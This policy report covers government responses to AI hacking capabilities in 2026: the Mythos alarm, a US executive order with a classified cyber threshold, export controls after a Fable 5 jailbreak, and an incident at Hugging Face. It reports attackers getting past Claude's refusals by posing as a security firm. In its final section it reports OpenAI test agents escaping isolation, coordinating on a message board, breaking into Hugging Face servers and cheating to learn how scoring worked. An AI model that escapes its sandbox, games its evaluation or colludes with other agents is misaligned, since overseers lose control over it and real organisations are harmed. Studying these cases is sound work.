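AISI's later results gave little support to the alarm about banks, because they showed an attack on a small network with nobody defending it, and large banks are among the better-defended targets. Anthropic's claims about operating systems and browsers were more relevant, since banks run the same software as everyone else. Regulators already had close relationships with the banks, which probably made it easy to call them in.

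In biology, the companies' own safeguards seem to have spared officials an immediate decision. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic went much further and kept the whole model off the market, yet officials became more active. Safeguards therefore can't fully explain why governments did so little about biology. Withholding the model may even have made the warning more convincing, since Anthropic was giving up sales. A cynic could answer that the publicity was very valuable, and Anthropic did plan to charge Glasswing members once their credits ran out.

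None of these reactions restricted the model. The finance officials issued warnings and held meetings, the lightest of the five kinds of response. Britain's response also included testing and defence. AISI published its evaluation, urged organisations to install updates, control access and keep proper logs, and referred them to an existing scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In June the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) described trying out frontier models in the government's own cyber-defence work. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) calls Mythos and GPT-5.5 a "step-change", but notes that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding. The main American measure, the cyber order of June 2026, came about eight weeks after the bank meeting.

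### The attack that drew a milder response

Anthropic reported a real attack in November 2025, five months before Mythos Preview. A group it called GTG-1002, which it believed the Chinese state was sponsoring, had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The attackers got past the model's refusals by pretending to be a security company doing legitimate tests. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The group broke into a small number of its targets. Claude also invented or overstated some of its findings, so the attackers had to check its work.

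The House Homeland Security Committee asked Dario Amodei to testify, and in December 2025 its members questioned Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for dangerous capabilities. No law appears to have followed from the hearing, and finance officials did not respond as they did in April.

One possible reason is that the campaign looked familiar. Governments have dealt with Chinese espionage for decades and have agencies and routines for it, so the AI could seem like a new tool for the same spying. Anthropic had also closed the accounts involved before the disclosure, and officials had no obvious next step. The evidence that the model had worked alone was also mixed, because people chose the targets and approved the main moves.

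Mythos Preview put far more people at risk than GTG-1002 had. Anthropic said that software used by nearly every bank and ministry had serious flaws, and that other developers would soon have models able to find them, which gave those institutions a deadline for repairs. GTG-1002 had already shown that attackers would use such models if they could get them. That should have made Anthropic's warning easier to believe, but the deadline seems to have influenced officials more than the earlier attack did.

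## The US order of June 2026 and its classified cyber threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after the Treasury secretary met the bank chiefs about Claude Mythos Preview. The order tells federal agencies to strengthen their defences against AI-assisted hacking. It also creates the label "covered frontier model" for models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. It invites developers to give officials early access to these models, though on paper developers can refuse at almost every stage.

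### How alarm over Mythos became an order

Officials' interest in AI rose sharply after Anthropic's April announcement, and their concern about a global cyber risk prompted Trump to sign the order, according to Claims Journal (2026). White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the work.

The order names no model and cites no test, but its measures fit the danger that Anthropic described. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) calls the order a notable departure for an administration that had resisted anything likely to slow AI development, and attributes the change to Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Evidence of a dangerous capability had a much clearer effect here than in any of the biology cases.

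Trump had planned to sign a version of the order on 21 May. He called off the signing a few hours before the ceremony, according to PPC Land (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) attributes the decision to his fear that the order would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar who still advised Trump, had argued against the draft.

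Government review would have been voluntary under the cancelled draft, although reports differ on this. The leaked text that Gizmodo obtained asked for voluntary access up to 90 days before a model's wider release, and it already contained the clause ruling out mandatory licensing. The day before the planned signing, Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, also reported that the vetting would be voluntary.

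The contrary report probably concerns an older draft. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* refers to an early, unsigned version that would have been mandatory, and says officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the spring on the planned order. Nobody appears to have published that version. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that some people involved wanted a mandatory scheme. It also says the cancelled order had "stricter requirements", which is fair if it refers to the 90 days. Officials therefore argued over a mandatory scheme but had dropped it by 21 May.

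The main change before the signing cut the review window from 90 days to 30. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called this a "minor win for the tech industry" in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and thought the order otherwise much the same as earlier drafts. The cut mattered because rivals keep improving while a model is under review. AISI estimated in February that hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length of puzzle that leading models can solve grows by about 55% in 90 days and by about 16% in 30.

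### What agencies have to do

Much of the order concerns defence, and this part is binding on federal agencies. The text in the Federal Register gave them 30 days, until 2 July, for most of the defensive work:

- The military and the committee responsible for national security systems had to give priority to protecting their own networks.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, had to issue compulsory instructions to civilian agencies. It also had to help states and operators of critical infrastructure get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.
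- The Treasury, working with the NSA and CISA, had to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws.
- The White House budget office had to look for existing grant money to support AI tools that detect flaws.

When several companies use AI models to search the same software for flaws, they may report the same flaw many times, along with false alarms, and the people who maintain the software have to sort through the reports. Mythos Preview had made this problem worse. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the searches, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to repair first and help distribute the repairs. Companies take part voluntarily.

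The organisations CISA must help include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, the kind of organisations that had no early access under Project Glasswing. Access to a model won't help a rural hospital much if nobody there has time to use it, but shared repairs could help.

Like DNA screening, these defences help no matter which model an attacker uses. Their weakness is funding, since the order relies on existing funds and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

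The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This directive applies existing criminal law and creates no new duty for developers.

### How a model becomes "covered"

Section 3 of the order, which covers the models themselves, gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified process for measuring hacking ability and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence from communications and protects sensitive government systems, decides the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

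The wording leaves some doubt about who decides whether a particular model meets the threshold. According to Mondaq's summary, the NSA director also makes the final decision on that. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

The same officials had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Suppose that an American company has nearly finished a model that does very well on its own hacking tests. Under the order, the process would go as follows:

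1. The company asks the government whether the model is likely to be covered. It may decline to ask, and the order doesn't require it to tell officials that the model exists.
2. Officials test the model on the classified benchmark. The company may decline to hand it over, and officials might then have to wait and test the public version.
3. If the model passes the threshold, it becomes a covered frontier model. The company has no veto over this decision, but the label alone doesn't oblige it to do anything.
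4. The government gets access for up to 30 days. The company may decline or offer fewer days.
5. The company and the government choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. The company may decline and pick its own partners, as Anthropic did for Glasswing.
6. The company releases the model to the public. It may decline any changes that officials ask for, since nothing in the order lets them block the release.

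The 30 days come before the release to "other trusted partners", and the order sets no length for those partners' early access. A company that follows every step could therefore wait much longer than 30 days before selling the model to the public.

The order also doesn't specify what should happen if the tests show that a model is too dangerous to release. Mitchell reported in May that the draft put off this question. The threshold therefore triggers an examination and possibly an early release to defenders. The order leaves any further decision to the company, or to officials using some other power.

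### GPT-5.6 before the rules existed

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was ready in June, before officials had finished the framework. Two White House offices asked the company to release it initially only to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

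OpenAI agreed, and said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The public launch came on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited one.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. But Axios' source said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6.

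The official was right about the law, but the episode shows that companies may find it hard to use their right to decline. OpenAI complied even though, as DW reports, it said openly that it did not want this kind of government access to become the "long-term default". It had a strong reason to comply because the Commerce Department had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

### The framework that nobody may photograph

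On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and many observers had therefore expected to read the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

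Officials presented the text to companies at the White House the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so companies have since worked largely from memory, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) on 9 September.

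Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August gives these details:

- A covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions.
- The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download, and says that nothing in it should restrict them after release.
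- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of government carry out the review, and they prefer to see a version close to the one that the company will release.

The companies' own employees may also have only limited access to a model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reads the reports this way and notes that earlier proposals had not covered companies' internal use of unreleased models. If the reading is correct, the restriction would address a real risk, but only during the weeks of the review, when staff could already have been using the model for months.

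The preference for near-final versions makes the test results more relevant to what customers will get. But officials also see the model late, when any serious problem would be expensive for the company to fix and the pressure to release would be strongest.

There is little public evidence of the framework's use. In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra, the company's next flagship model. He told Axios, in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), that the review was voluntary, "but we of course did it". He called the process productive. Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have published the review's findings or said whether the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework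 itself was still unpublished on 10 September.

### Should the threshold be secret?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy nonprofit quoted by Nolan, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what it contains. Outsiders can't check whether a secret threshold is sensible or whether the government applies it equally to rival companies. Firms that haven't been told the threshold also can't tell whether their next model will meet it.

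There are good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret. Developers could train their models on published test problems, which would make the scores meaningless. If the tests use real, unpatched software flaws, publishing the tests would help attackers. The NSA may also not want foreign governments to know which abilities worry it most.

These reasons apply to the test problems and perhaps to the exact threshold. They are much less convincing for the framework, which is mostly about procedure: how a company approaches the government, how officials protect its model and how they choose partners. AISI published Mythos Preview's scores on its cyber ranges and described the tasks in general terms. The US government could likewise describe its threshold broadly, for example as the ability to take over a simulated company network unaided, and keep the network's details secret.

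Nolan reports that smaller developers fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies with less advanced systems will probably not be reviewed, so they would avoid the delay but still face this disadvantage. Publishing the framework wouldn't remove the disadvantage, but it would let customers see how much a government review means.

### Cyber without biology

The order sets a threshold for hacking but none for help with biological or chemical weapons. A model with expert-level biology skills but ordinary hacking skills would fall below the threshold, however dangerous it was. The order also gives the health department no named role, though it lets the lead agencies involve others.

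One defence of this choice is that hacking is easier to measure, since a cyber range gives a score far sooner than a laboratory trial of novice uplift does. The danger from hacking also looked more urgent in June. A general-purpose model that crosses the cyber threshold will often be strong in biology too, so officials could test for that while they have access to the model.

That would still leave out specialised biology models and the open models that the framework excludes. The framework's reported wording, "national security risks", might be broad enough to include biology, but the label it defines comes from an order that mentions only cyber capabilities. The voluntary accord that six companies signed in September does name biosecurity and chemical threats, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord calls for the companies to monitor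 their own models for these dangers but doesn't add biology to the NSA's threshold.

### Why the NSA?

Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who has co-sponsored a bill to put AI oversight under civilian leadership, told Fortune that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, so it may want to use some of the flaws that a new model finds before anyone repairs them. Under Trump's national security memorandum of June, NSA staff are due to get the most capable models, so the agency will probably use the models it judges.

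The case for the NSA rests on its expertise. It employs many of the government's best hackers and knows what foreign attackers can already do, so it is well placed to judge whether a model adds anything. Others are also involved. The director has to consult other officials, though he or she can overrule them, and several agencies take part in the reviews. CAISI, a civilian body, carried out the further tests of GPT-5.6.

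The conflict of interest would matter less if the government promised not to use a company's model for its own operations during the review. The order says access should be subject to rules on "use" and nondisclosure, which could include such a promise. Those rules should be in the framework, which outsiders can't see, so they can't check whether the promise was made.

### Can a voluntary scheme bind anyone?

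The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The clearest gap involves Chinese developers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen.

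The framework can still be useful without them. American closed models have reached each new level of hacking ability first, and AISI put the best open models four to seven months behind. Reviewing the leading closed models could therefore warn officials about what anyone will be able to download later that year. That warning would give defenders time to prepare, if the companies cooperate.

Mondaq's lawyers expect companies to comply, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary than what the Biden administration had. The GPT-5.6 episode supports their view that companies face pressure to comply, but it is only one case, and a two-week delay is mild compared with what most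 licensing systems can impose.

The critics who call the scheme toothless and those who call it coercive are mostly talking about different companies. The scheme gives the government no leverage over a Chinese laboratory or an American developer of open models. A large American company with a closed model has much more to lose, including government contracts and foreign customers.

Companies under this informal pressure also lack the protections that a licensing law would normally give them, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. The order expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned, according to Tom's Hardware, that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners as a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department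 had labelled it a supply-chain risk shortly before the Mythos announcement, barring defence contractors from using its technology, and the company had sued to overturn the decision.

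## The export controls on Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. No government has responded more strongly to evidence of a dangerous capability. The evidence in this case was mainly one report that researchers had found a way past a safeguard, and the department and Anthropic never agreed on how much the report showed.

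### From release to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and relied partly on safety classifiers to block requests that could help an attacker.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours testing these safeguards before the launch and found no "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release. A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House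 ended Anthropic's Fable* said only that officials had been told and did not object.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing Fable 5. Its researchers got past a safeguard and obtained information about cyberattacks that the model should have withheld. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on 11 June, during a White House call about another subject. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos. Jassy did so the same day, but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's rivals. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

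Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Dario Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

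The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, as Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports. It said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. But it didn't say what those users might do with them, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

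Allies lost access to Fable 5 along with adversaries. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using it (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by the following Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. The first concession came on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's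 Mythos* (2026).

The version with fewer safeguards returned first, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. This order makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the model, because they could check a list of institutions but not the whole public.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming more often than before.

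*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the commitments recorded in Lutnick's letter withdrawing the controls. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

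Anthropic published a longer list of promises:

- It will give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- It will promptly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
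- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic announced no new way to check users' nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear how the company had met the department's concern about foreign access. The objection in the letter of 12 June was to foreign users, but the known remedies were a better filter and closer cooperation. The licence requirement seems to have worked mainly as leverage.

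### Export law and a model on a server

The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can privately notify a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally needs.

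BIS also doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments to send an is-informed letter, although they review ordinary licence applications. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that this letter had not gone through an interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026).

Export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Under the letter, Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to let a British engineer on a work visa use Fable 5 at its offices. US citizens and permanent residents were exempt.

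BIS had often sent such letters to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These letters typically concern particular customers, whereas the Anthropic letter covered foreign nationals everywhere. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls that breadth unprecedented. One provision the letter cited concerns military intelligence users from a limited set of countries, so it was an odd basis for cutting off Britain or Japan. The letter also cited a power in the 2018 act to place interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before.

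According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had not used export controls to limit access to an AI model before. A Biden-era rule would have controlled model weights, the numbers that make up a model, but the Trump administration rescinded it.

Using a model over the internet probably doesn't count as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not the same as releasing it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

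The department could argue that access to a model's answers can reveal the technology. In "distillation", a rival collects huge numbers of a model's answers and trains its own model on them. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer might itself be controlled technology if it helps someone build tools for a cyberattack. Harvard Law Review finds both arguments weak. BIS doesn't treat the possibility of reverse-engineering a program as a release of its source code, and the letter restricted whole models, not particular answers.

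Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein thought the letter at least had a plausible legal framework, unlike the Pentagon's earlier action against the company. Legion Legaltech challenged the controls in court on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew them a week later, before the court could decide whether they were legal.

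### What the Amazon report showed

Anthropic said on the day of the shutdown that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all already known. It later tested other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, but every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

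Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that defenders need the ability in question to find and repair flaws. She adds that other models, including foreign ones that US export controls can't reach, already have almost all of Fable 5's capabilities or soon will.

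Moussouris's account is useful because she had read the report and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But Anthropic chose to show her the report, and officials have not published a reply. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the report, so the number of signatures is better evidence of the models' value to defenders than of what Amazon found.

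Moussouris had written that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed, and that trying would make the model worse for defence. She was partly wrong, because Anthropic blocked the reported technique almost completely, but the fix also hurt legitimate users, as she had warned.

Officials gave a far more serious account of the jailbreak. Trump's adviser David Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Nolan, Semafor also reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. It was unclear what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

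Kessler said in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body responsible for such assessments. The department doesn't appear to have published that evaluation. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The public evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow question of what Amazon's researchers obtained.

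### Two baselines

The disagreement was largely about what the jailbroken Fable 5 should be compared with. Anthropic compared it with other models that anyone could already use. Those models found the same flaws, so by that comparison an attacker gained nothing from the jailbroken model.

Officials seem to have compared what Amazon's researchers obtained with what Fable 5 allows when its safeguards work. Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5 with safeguards added, and Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. If one blocked request could get through, more dangerous ones might too. Anthropic's tests of weaker models don't rule this out, because they cover only what the researchers obtained.

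Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, creating a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A jailbreak could therefore get past the classifiers and still reach only harmless material. Anthropic says this is what happened here.

The best way to settle this would be to try the technique on tasks that only Mythos-level models can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but no outside tester appears to have published results confirming this. Officials had reason to ask for that test, but much less reason to assume its result.

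### Scoring the jailbreak

Governments and companies had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version after Fable 5 returned. It combines scores on four criteria into a rating from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below.

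Neither side has published scores for the Amazon jailbreak, but their public statements suggest how each might score it:

| Criterion | Anthropic's likely view | Officials' likely view |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | 0, because weaker public models found the same flaws | Up to 4, the top score, if it made a "cyber weapon" usable |
| Breadth: how many different targets or attacks does it work for? | Low, because the technique was narrow | High, if the technique could unlock other Mythos abilities |
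| Ease of weaponization: how little effort does an attack then take? | Fairly low, because a few minor flaws are far from a working attack | High, because the model wrote exploit code for one flaw |
| Discoverability: how easily could an attacker get the technique? | 0, because Amazon reported it confidentially | High, if a Chinese-linked group had already used it |

Anthropic had told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple, as evidence that the finding was minor. The third row makes that argument awkward because a simple technique scores higher on ease of weaponization.

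That would not change Anthropic's result. Under the draft rules, scoring stops when the capability gain is 0, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The officials' scores would probably put it at High or Critical. Even if the two sides agreed on breadth, ease and discoverability, their ratings could be at opposite ends of the scale because they used different baselines for capability gain.

Anthropic illustrates how much the baseline matters with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a severe rating. A jailbreak that led to the same finding today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

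The framework therefore adopts the post-AI baseline that Anthropic used in its defence. This avoids blocking defenders needlessly, but it brings back the "boiling frog" problem. As public models improve, a jailbreak that would have been alarming a year earlier can score zero.

The rules also deal badly with the officials' main worry, that a technique could unlock other abilities. Breadth partly covers this, but it doesn't count if the demonstrated gain is zero. Officials could still argue for a higher rating, because assessors may raise the final rating above the calculated one. A more direct solution would be to give testers a fixed period to find the most dangerous result they can get with the technique, and to score capability gain on that result. The first reported result may be much less dangerous.

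### Did the Pentagon dispute matter?

Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had wanted a contract allowing it to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it had never applied to a US business.

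Some evidence supports this suspicion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated after the shutdown, writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, according to Fortune (2026). The letter also went to only one company, although Jassy had told Bessent he was worried about all the leading models. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were simply extreme national security hawks.

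But Hegseth's pleasure doesn't show that he was involved in the decision, which came through the Treasury, the White House and Commerce. In April, both sides had tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from the company's dealings with the rest of the government, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). Sacks denied any connection. The administration also lifted the controls after 18 days, which would be surprisingly soon if it mainly wanted to hurt the company.

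A separate dispute over access to Mythos may have mattered more. In the weeks before the shutdown, the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to receive the earlier Mythos model. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

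According to Herrera and Nolan, *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's report gave officials an opportunity to do what part of the government already wanted. This would help explain why so much of a letter prompted by a jailbreak was about foreign access.

The Pentagon dispute probably reduced goodwill on both sides and may have made officials quicker to use a harsh measure, but it doesn't explain why they acted in June and against these two models. Mythos's hacking ability and the arguments over who had access to it explain that better.

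The treatment of GPT-5.6 also suggests that revenge was not the whole explanation. OpenAI had no comparable conflict with the Pentagon, yet officials had the company limit the model to approved partners at first. The limited release began on 26 June, the same day Commerce partly restored Mythos 5.

The government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 but threatened Anthropic with prosecution. This could reflect favouritism, but the cases also differed in other ways. GPT-5.6 was not yet public and OpenAI agreed to the request, whereas Fable 5 was already in use and officials say Anthropic refused to withdraw it.

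### The bar at Mythos level

An administration official told Axios that other models then on the market were not national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos's level. Any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration, the official said, so that the government could make sure its national security systems were ready.

This is a capability threshold, but nobody has published a test for it. It is also hard to reconcile with the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime".

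When asked in July how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the route in the order.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. The June letter set no test that Anthropic could have passed in advance. The company didn't dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

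It is also worrying that officials learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak because Jassy mentioned it on a call about something else. They might never have heard about an equally serious jailbreak of another model. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn of "governance by streetlight", in which the government responds to whatever it happens to notice and misses what developers conceal.

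## AI agents that hacked real organisations, and OpenAI's Critical cyber rating

In July 2026, about a month after the Fable 5 order, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents had done it. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI declared that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical, the higher of the two cyber levels in its Preparedness Framework.

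The break-ins led to a Senate investigation and federal work on how companies report incidents. They probably also helped bring about the accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September. The Critical rating is much harder to connect to any government action. Officials reviewed Astra with OpenAI's agreement, and OpenAI released the model two days after announcing the rating.

### The attack on Hugging Face

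OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which a model has to exploit a software flaw. The models worked as agents, meaning they could run programs and take many steps without a person approving each one. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block risky hacking and relied on isolation instead. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

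OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the problems had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that the agents rarely gave up on them. From 8 July some agents reached the internet through a flaw in software that OpenAI ran internally. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of its servers. OpenAI later found that they had downloaded four private code repositories.

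METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' behaviour. More than 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Most already had the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly assumed that OpenAI's scoring also checked how they had got it, and the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

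OpenAI thinks the attack shows that the abilities AISI measured on its cyber ranges carry over to real systems. That is largely right, because AISI's ranges had no defenders and the agents broke into Hugging Face, a working company with a security team. But that team detected and stopped the intrusion, and the agents had used an unusually large amount of computing power.

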